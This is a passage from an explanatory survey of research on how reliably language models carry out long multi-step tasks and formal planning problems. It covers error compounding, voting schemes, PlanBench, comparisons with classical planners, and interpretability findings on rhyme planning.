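Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, even though the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on the first turn. A single-step test would have missed most of this difference.

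The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, couldn't manage more than six. With reasoning, the results were very different:

| Model, with written reasoning | Words added in one turn at 80% success | Error rate this implies per word |
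|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the basic formula, so it holds only if the error rate is constant and errors are independent. These figures aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because they use a stricter success rate and the models received all the words at once. The figures also date from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

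Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the words doesn't matter when adding up a list, so a network could in principle learn to add them all in parallel. They therefore ran a second test in which models multiplied a chain of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), where order does matter. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models could multiply many more with it.

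### How past mistakes cause new ones

As a run goes on, the text gets longer, which can by itself make a model lose information, and it contains more of the model's own mistakes. Either change could make the model less accurate. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues gave models an altered record of earlier turns, in which either every answer was correct or a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

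When their history contained only correct answers, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. But every model without written reasoning, including the largest, got worse as the share of wrong answers in its history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning.

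A model is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier work contains mistakes, probably because it learned to continue a text in the most likely way. A column of totals full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency is useful when a user gives three examples of a format and wants a fourth.

Self-conditioning violates the basic formula's assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent. Each mistake raises the chance of another, so a model that starts at 99% accuracy gets less accurate as it makes mistakes. This makes no difference in a task that has to be flawless, because the first error already spoils the run. In a task that allows some errors, however, a few early mistakes can lead to enough others that the task fails.

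Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards a right answer rather than a likely continuation, and the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started fairly fresh. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

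Other remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the last figure from earlier turns, but not for a task in which turn 80 depends on something from turn 3.

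The effect probably also occurs outside artificial sums. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests of agents, and estimate that a similar effect was involved in 20% to 48% of the failures. The estimate is rough because it depends on their judgment of the notes. In one case, an agent on a simulated shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

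### 196 calls in a row

A test with tools is a harder case for the formula. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a code of 32 characters. It updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. A single wrong digit scrambles the final code, so the model can't guess it or get it nearly right.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that could reason in writing. In the main version, ordinary programs did all the arithmetic. The model had to call them in the right order and copy the four numbers from one call to the next, moving them to new positions after each round. A complete run takes 196 calls: two to set up, three for each of the 64 rounds and two to finish. At a step accuracy of 99%, the basic formula predicts a 14% success rate.

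Pai and Xian used two companies that run the model for customers:

| Provider | Correct code | Wrong code | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 |

On Fireworks, 21 of 34 completed runs were correct, or 62%. Counting the 71 sessions that never gave an answer as failures lowers the rate to 21 of 105, or 20%. The 20% is too low because the 71 include runs that the researchers aborted while developing the test, and the 62% is too high because an agent that loops or stops halfway has also failed. Under the basic formula, 62% corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.8% and 20% to about 99.2%. Both authors work for a company, LeanMCP, and describe these counts as provisional.

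The failures clustered at particular points. Nearly half of the 71 Fireworks sessions without an answer stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. A constant chance of error at each step would almost never produce the same eight-round gap seven times.

The largest effect came from whether the software connecting the model to its tools returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. The model could keep going for all 196 calls with that reasoning, but runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls without it. This seems to contradict the running-total experiment, where reasoning models did well without their old reasoning. That may be because the latest total is always visible in that task, whereas the model in the MD5 task apparently used its reasoning to keep track of which number belonged in which position.

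In a second version, other copies of the model also did the arithmetic, and a majority vote among three answers decided the result of each operation. Pai and Xian say that this version also produced correct codes, but they don't give its success rate. Keeping track of the state was harder than calculating, and correcting every arithmetic error in a failed run didn't save it if the main model had copied a number wrongly.

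### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) returned to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. By the basic formula, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right has no realistic chance of finishing. Their system finished without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and didn't use outside programs to work out the moves.

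The system makes a new call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a simple strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which the system passes on to the next call. No call contains a long history, so the model can't lose its place in one or imitate its past mistakes.

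A million short calls would still produce many errors, so the system takes a vote on each move. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. The strength of this rule is easiest to work out if there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any series of votes that the right answer wins by k, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a series that the wrong answer wins by k. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Since every winning series has a mirror image like this, the same ratio holds for the vote as a whole:

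chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task with s steps, this has to happen s times:

chance of no errors = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

This is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use. With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, it gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
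| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, but increases the total number of calls only from about 3.2 million to 4.3 million. For longer tasks, the required lead, k, has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 short answers, which is better than the 99% accuracy in the table, and a lead of three votes was enough.

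Voting on whole sequences would be much less efficient. Two 100-move answers count as the same only if every move matches, so agreement becomes less likely with each added move. The method therefore needs very small steps.

### When voting fails

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model gives the right answer on some step only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. One such step can ruin the whole run, even if the model's average accuracy is very high.

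Something close to this happened at step 10,241 of the million-move run, which needed 18 votes because many answers read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of a full stack. The answers with this mistake disagreed about the resulting position, so their votes were split and the right answer won. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. To reduce this, they discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

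The task suited the method in other ways. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. The position of the disks contained everything the next call needed, and the system could check whether two answers matched by comparing them exactly. Few office tasks are like this. A lawyer drafting a contract can't easily divide the work into a million pieces that make sense on their own, and two good versions of a clause rarely match word for word.

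Meyerson and colleagues treat how to split up a task as an open problem, but they also ran a small test that left the splitting to the model. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini voted on how to break up multiplication problems as well as on the answers. The system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. There is a standard way to break multiplication into parts, so this is a modest step towards general planning.

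### Hard steps and looking ahead

Step-by-step voting failed on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the player must swap the colours by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 checkers a side need 195. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy, made a separate call for each move and used the same voting rule with a lead of three. The models could reason in writing but had no tools.

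OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with 14, never with 15 and 96% of the time with 16. Length alone can't explain that pattern, since the task with 16 takes 33 more moves than the one with 15.

The reason was a handful of hard steps on which the models were wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Most steps had almost no errors. On the hard ones, the models normally chose a good move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. In a long run of identical red checkers, o4-mini left one out, while GPT-5.2 added a blue one. SortBench found similar errors in long lists. Different models mostly had different hard steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models would help.

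Their own remedy uses the fact that a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% two steps earlier.

LEAD first collects several separate predictions of the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the move. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then decides the disputed move by a vote among the rest. Writing further ahead can expose a position that no longer makes sense, so the model can correct it before the system commits to it.

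| Checkers a side | o4-mini, voting only | o4-mini, LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 76% |

GPT-5.2's success rate also rose from 0% to 100% with 15 checkers a side. But LEAD uses many more tokens than voting alone. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, or about 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per solution with voting alone. LEAD also relies on disagreement among predictions to find the hard steps. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's first predictions sometimes agreed on a wrong move, and Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 predictions per step to prevent this.

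LEAD can catch an error before it accepts a move, but it never goes back to change a move it has accepted. Many real tasks, such as programming, allow that. The formula for flawless runs is of little use for such work, because the agent can fail at a step several times and still finish. It applies much better to actions that may be permanent, such as sending emails or deleting files.

### A constant failure rate

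For most real tasks, nobody knows how many steps there are or how accurate a model is at each. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring length in human working time instead, as the research organisation METR does in its tests of agents. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

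chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. An agent with a long half-life can therefore be limited to very short tasks at the reliability a bank or hospital would want.

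Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results fairly well, which suggests that long tasks consist of many parts and that failing at any one of them ruins the whole. But a good fit doesn't show that the failure rate is the same for every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 43 minutes. Based on that figure alone, Ord's formula gives the agent a chance of less than one in 10,000 of finishing a ten-hour task. Its actual average is 25%, because it finishes half of the ten-hour tasks in the second group and almost none in the first.

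## Planning as a formal problem

In most of the long tests described so far, the model either had the steps in advance or could follow a simple rule. Planning requires it to choose the steps itself. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than ChatGPT, define this problem precisely enough that a program can check any proposed answer.

### Four blocks and one hand

A planning problem consists of a set of possible facts, a set of actions, a start and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, the action leads to a new state:

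s′ = (s without the facts that a makes false) plus the facts that a makes true

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. In the classical version of the problem, the planner knows the whole state, and only its own actions change that state, in predictable ways.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use this definition to test language models on Blocksworld, where a single hand moves blocks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

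| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty |
| Put down X | Holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | Holding X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear, hand is empty | Holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |
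| Stack X on Y | Holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | Holding X, Y is clear |

In one of the problems, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to have orange on red. The hand can't pick up orange while yellow is on it, and it can't hold two blocks at once. So the shortest plan is to unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan was valid but took six steps, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table, which the goal didn't require.

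Finding any valid plan can be much easier than finding the shortest. In Blocksworld, a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. To find the shortest plan, it has to work out which blocks can stay where they are and which can go straight to their final place. No known method does this quickly in every case. The number of possible arrangements also grows fast, from 73 with four blocks to nearly 59 million with ten.

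Executing the four steps above requires keeping track of the blocks but not choosing any actions. A planner needs some of the same skill because it has to work out the result of each action before choosing one.

### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

PlanBench comes from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and the best-known defender of the view that language models can't plan. In the main test, each prompt gave GPT-4 the rules of Blocksworld in English, one solved example, and a new problem. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of 600 problems, or 34.3%.

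In another test, GPT-4 was given a sequence of actions and correctly described the resulting state 31.8% of the time. If GPT-4 had found its plans by working out the result of each action, this task should have been easier than planning. The planning and prediction scores aren't strictly comparable, because a prediction counted only if the whole state was right, but they suggest that GPT-4 was producing plans in some other way.

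To investigate this, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names of the objects, facts and actions in the problems with misleading words or random strings. "Pick up" might become "attack", for instance. The prompt still stated every precondition and effect, so the problem was the same, and the change makes no difference to ordinary planning programs.

The language models of the time planned much worse when the names in a problem were misleading. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report that, without a solved example in the prompt, misleading names reduced Claude 3 Opus from 356 correct plans out of 600 to none, and GPT-4 from 210 to one. Prompts that asked for step-by-step working had largely failed to improve planning.

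Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were using "approximate retrieval", which means recalling plans for similar problems from their training text. If a model relies on words like "stack" and "block" to find a plan, it has no way to find one when those words are removed.

Familiar words help people follow a problem too, and most people would do worse with rules about attacking unnamed objects. But a careful person with a pencil would probably still solve some problems with five blocks or fewer. These models' drop to zero is strong evidence that they depended on familiar wording.

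### Pairing a model with a checker

GPT-4 was also bad at spotting faulty solutions. In one of the group's experiments, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Letting GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, an arrangement in which an outside program checks the model's plans. The model proposes a plan, and a checker, such as the standard validation program VAL, goes through it action by action. If the plan fails, the checker sends the model feedback, which may be as little as "try again" or may list every fault. The model then proposes another plan, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

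With up to 15 rounds of feedback, models solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. On Blocksworld with misleading names, they solved only about 10%. A checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to come up with a good one.

Any plan that passes the checker is correct according to its rules, but someone has to get those rules right. The group suggested that a model could draft the rules and a human expert could correct them once for each kind of problem. They point out that programmers already work in roughly this way, since tests show whether code does its job. Few other kinds of work have a ready-made checker.

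The same paper criticised the rush to build agents and attributed it to confusing "acting" with "planning". A model that can call a booking service can buy a plane ticket, but this doesn't ensure that the flight, the hotel and the meeting fit together.

### Kambhampati's later view

A few months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. Kambhampati's group tested it in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) and found that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the versions with misleading names. On Logistics, it solved 94% with the original names and 52% with the names changed. Earlier models had solved only a few percent of the renamed Blocksworld problems.

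The group's first report on o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), called it surprisingly effective but not robust, because its accuracy declined quickly as plans got longer. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) With random strings for names, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems and took nearly two minutes per problem on average. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

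The group could maintain its claim about ordinary language models by treating reasoning models as a separate category. But o1 is also a network that writes one token at a time, so the group's own results no longer fitted the broader claim that such systems cannot plan by themselves. The criticism about robustness held up longer. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reported that o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first among the language models at 63.4%, but warned that success in well-known domains might come from recalling old solutions.

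Kambhampati's more recent papers are about the reasoning text that models write. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that this text improves performance but call it dangerous to assume that it shows how a model thinks. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), also from his group, argues that the text can help a model even if it makes no sense to a reader, and that it seems unwise to rely on it for safety monitoring. These claims are much narrower than "LLMs can't plan", but they still support using a checker, since a sensible-looking explanation doesn't prove that the plan below it works.

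### 360 new tasks

The strongest evidence that language models can now solve formal planning problems comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a set of rules, such as those of Blocksworld, and a task is one problem within it.

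These tasks are much larger than the ones in PlanBench, where no task needs more than 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps. The models received the rules in the formal language that planning programs use, along with two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist. They had one attempt per task and no tools, but they could reason in writing. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

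For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each. LAMA is a common baseline in such studies, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
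| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but with one attempt per task, that lead is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner. A longer time limit might also have helped the classical programs. Still, Gemini solved 245 of these tasks without tools, which shows that it can plan in the formal sense. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved only 20.

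The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
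| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers that take samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares in a grid | 22 | 15 | 14 |

The models did best where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, for example, picking up every spanner on the way to the gate is enough. A classical planner searches for a solution to each task separately, while a model can find the rule once and apply it. In its written reasoning for Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple strategy of first putting every block on the table.

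Such rules help less in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. Gemini solved a third of these tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved about half. The gap was even larger in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up the work and send back their data.

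GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps. By the basic formula for compounding errors, a model needs a step accuracy of about 99.96% to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. The plan is impressive as execution but is weaker evidence of foresight, because it was for Miconic, where the lift can serve one passenger after another. GPT-5 solved 35 of the 45 Miconic tasks and Gemini solved 36, while all three classical planners solved every one. Since such a simple strategy works, the two models probably failed the other tasks by losing track of something rather than by choosing a bad strategy.

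Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners. The classical planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. A classical planner's rules also ensure that any plan it returns is valid, and many such planners will eventually find a plan if there is one. A language model may return a faulty plan or miss an easy one, so the researchers needed VAL to check its plans. The test also didn't ask for the shortest plans, a task where classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

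### How much the names still matter

Every successful model did worse with random names, except on a few domains. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Recognising familiar puzzles could explain part of Gemini's high score with random names, but it can't be the main reason. In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, and it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. It never identified the other four domains. Random names lowered its total by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

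Some names, however, disrupt planning more than random ones do. Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used a language model to search for names that would disrupt planning as much as possible. These attacks reduced the performance of strong reasoning models, and even of more robust planning systems, by over 70%. The models still showed some understanding of the renamed domain but failed to plan in it. This is compatible with the result for random names, because Zhu's names were chosen to cause failure. Neither kind of renaming would affect a classical planner.

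Models from the same year also differ greatly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench without tools. On Blocksworld with misleading names, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. On Logistics with ordinary names, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% and GPT-5.4 solved 49%.

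GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly low, averaging 28% across the four PlanBench sets in the study, while GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%. This is most likely because GPT-5.4 did much less written reasoning, as it probably also did in one of the multiplication tests. Anyone who tested only GPT-5.4 in that setting might conclude that language models still can't plan.

La Malfa and colleagues then had the models translate each problem into formal rules, correct the translation using error reports, and pass it to a classical planner. Kambhampati and colleagues had called translation a severely limited role for a language model, but it was enough to raise GPT-5.4 to 100% on three of the four sets and 90% on the other. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, because it had already been making very few errors.

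### A tempting first step

Two papers from 2026 reach more pessimistic conclusions than Corrêa and colleagues. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning differs from planning, because a model that picks whatever looks best at each step ignores the later consequences of that choice.

They tested this on questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of facts. Suppose the question is which currency people use in the country where the singer Freddie Mercury was born. In his entry, the link "nationality: United Kingdom" looks promising because it leads straight to a country and its currency. The right path goes through his birthplace, Zanzibar, to Tanzania and its shilling. An agent that follows the nationality link can take every later step correctly and still answer "pound".

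Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, for their main experiments and compared three ways of choosing links. The first took the best-looking link at each step. The second, called beam search, kept several of the best-looking paths. The third looked ahead by simulating where each link would lead. Every question came with a part of the database that contained a valid path, so missing information couldn't explain the failures.

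As the paths grew longer, the first method's accuracy fell steeply, and beam search helped only a little. Both often went wrong within the first few choices and rarely recovered. Looking ahead made early mistakes less common and easier to recover from. Most of the difference between the methods came from the first choice. All three did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced a tempting wrong one.

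They also proved that choosing actions by local appeal can be arbitrarily bad. For any scoring rule that prefers action A to action B, there is a possible world in which A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads to a prize of any size. A planner that follows the rule will choose A. Keeping several paths doesn't solve this, because the world can contain enough attractive dead ends to push the good path off the list. Looking one step further ahead is enough to find the prize in some of these worlds, but limited lookahead can fail in the same way if the prize lies beyond the point where the search stops.

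The proof applies only to a system that commits to each action based on a local score. The paper's weak point is that Wang and colleagues count ordinary written reasoning as such a system, although a model that writes thousands of tokens before its first action can try one beginning, see it fail and try another. Gemini and GPT-5 could do this in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which may be why they solved problems that a purely short-sighted method would not. The result is more relevant to agents that act after little thought, especially where an action is hard to undo.

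Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, FLARE, in which the agent simulates several possible futures, compares its options by their simulated outcomes, takes one action and then plans again. The small Llama model with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The missing ability could therefore come from the software around the model, much as Newport expected when he wrote about combining language models with programs that simulate the future.

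### Finding one path or knowing them all

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the second critical paper, splits planning into parts. It tests 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about planning problems. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that could keep notes in files.

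Huang and colleagues asked whether one general planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

chance of a right answer = σ(θ − b)

The function σ turns the gap into a probability, which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. Their alternative assumes that each question needs two abilities at once:

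chance of a right answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

In this version, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 10% chance on the second has only a 9% chance overall. This version fitted the answers modestly better, predicting 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a version with a single ability.

The first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, covers single steps, such as working out the state after an action or finding the first fault in a plan. It improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, covers questions about everything that could happen, such as whether any sequence of actions can make a certain fact true, or which facts must be true at some point in every valid plan. It hardly improved with model size, written reasoning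 or notes.

With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93% of the plan-checking questions, 57% of those on whether a fact was reachable, and only 7% of a harder type on whether an action could ever become possible. Its score on reachable facts rose to 70% when the prompt included a complete list of reachable states. The score fell to 35% when the model had to write a program to produce the list, mainly because its code described the problem wrongly. The model still answered correctly whenever its program produced the right list.

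Huang and colleagues infer that the model can use such a list but has trouble producing one. This holds for reachable facts. For facts that must be true at some point in every plan, the complete list didn't help, and the score fell from 54% to 52%. The second ability may therefore be less of a single skill than its name suggests.

These results don't contradict the high scores of Gemini and GPT-5. Huang and colleagues tested far smaller models, and they acknowledge that leading commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which they didn't test, might behave differently. The tasks also differ. A valid plan needs only one path to the goal, and a model can find one without knowing what else is possible. It needs that wider knowledge to show that a goal is unreachable, to prove that no shorter plan exists, or to avoid moves that can't be undone. Such moves can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable,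 and Gemini did worse in Sokoban than in any other domain.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the word "planning" more loosely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, the researchers could already detect internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit", which both fit the rhyme.

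The researchers then changed the signals to see whether they affected the line. When they suppressed the one for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the model had selected a final word in advance, and that word influenced the ones leading up to it.

This resembles formal planning in that an end point determines earlier steps. The model also did this without any written reasoning, which counts against Newport's claim that a network whose information flows in one direction can't look ahead. But mistakes matter much less in a line of verse than in a puzzle like Sokoban. Hundreds of openings can lead to "rabbit", and a clumsy word in the middle rarely makes the ending impossible, whereas a misplaced box can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable. The model looked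 ahead by about six words, and the experiment doesn't show that it compared whole lines before choosing one.

Newport's own example, the poem whose last line had to reverse its first, is closer to a formal planning problem. The first line completely determines the last, so a poet has to check that the first line makes sense backwards before writing the rest. A model that picks a rhyme one line ahead could still fail at that poem.

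## Whether planning needs exact memory and calculation

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks without tools, yet an early version of the same model got five of 35 multiplications wrong in Anand's informal test. Evidently a model can plan to some extent without calculating reliably. Judging whether this refutes the premise that general planning depends on memory, arithmetic and sorting requires a definition of "depends".

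The claim that planning needs exact memory and calculation could mean that these operations are part of what planning is (the component reading). It could also mean that a planner has to perform them itself, in its head or its network (the internal reading), or only that a planner needs dependable results from somewhere, perhaps a notebook or a program (the access reading).

The critics' argument depends on planning requiring a model to remember and calculate exactly without tools, because most of their evidence concerns what models get wrong unaided. If access to tools is enough, a model that multiplies badly can still plan with a calculator, and critics would have to show that agents can't get or use one. The claim that exact memory and calculation are components of planning is partly true by definition, since a planner in the formal sense has to work out the state that each action leads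 to. But the formal definition doesn't mention multiplication or sorting, and it doesn't specify whether the planner must work out those states itself or can use a tool.

### Eight deliveries and £550

Suppose a furniture shop has to make eight deliveries on Friday and can spend £550. It has one van, and couriers have sent quotes for the rest.

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hire a second van | about £900 |
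| Own van makes six deliveries, courier makes two | £388 + £174 = £562 |
| Own van makes seven deliveries, courier makes one | £412 + £129 = £541 |

A rough estimate is enough to reject the second van, because even if the estimate is off by 5%, the true cost is still at least £855. With the same error, the second plan could cost anywhere between £534 and £590, so the shop needs the exact sum. In general, an exact sum matters when the possible error in the estimate is larger than the distance to the limit. Small models often get the tens digit wrong by two, which would turn £562 into £542 and make the plan look affordable.

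Choosing the cheapest courier doesn't require sorting the quotes. The planner can go through nine quotes once, remembering the lowest so far, which takes eight comparisons. The route needs even less precision. Seven stops can be visited in 5,040 orders, but if the driver only has to finish by six o'clock, any order that meets the deadline is good enough. Loading the van does require an exact order, because the furniture for the last stop goes in first, but the planner can write down the seven names instead of remembering them.

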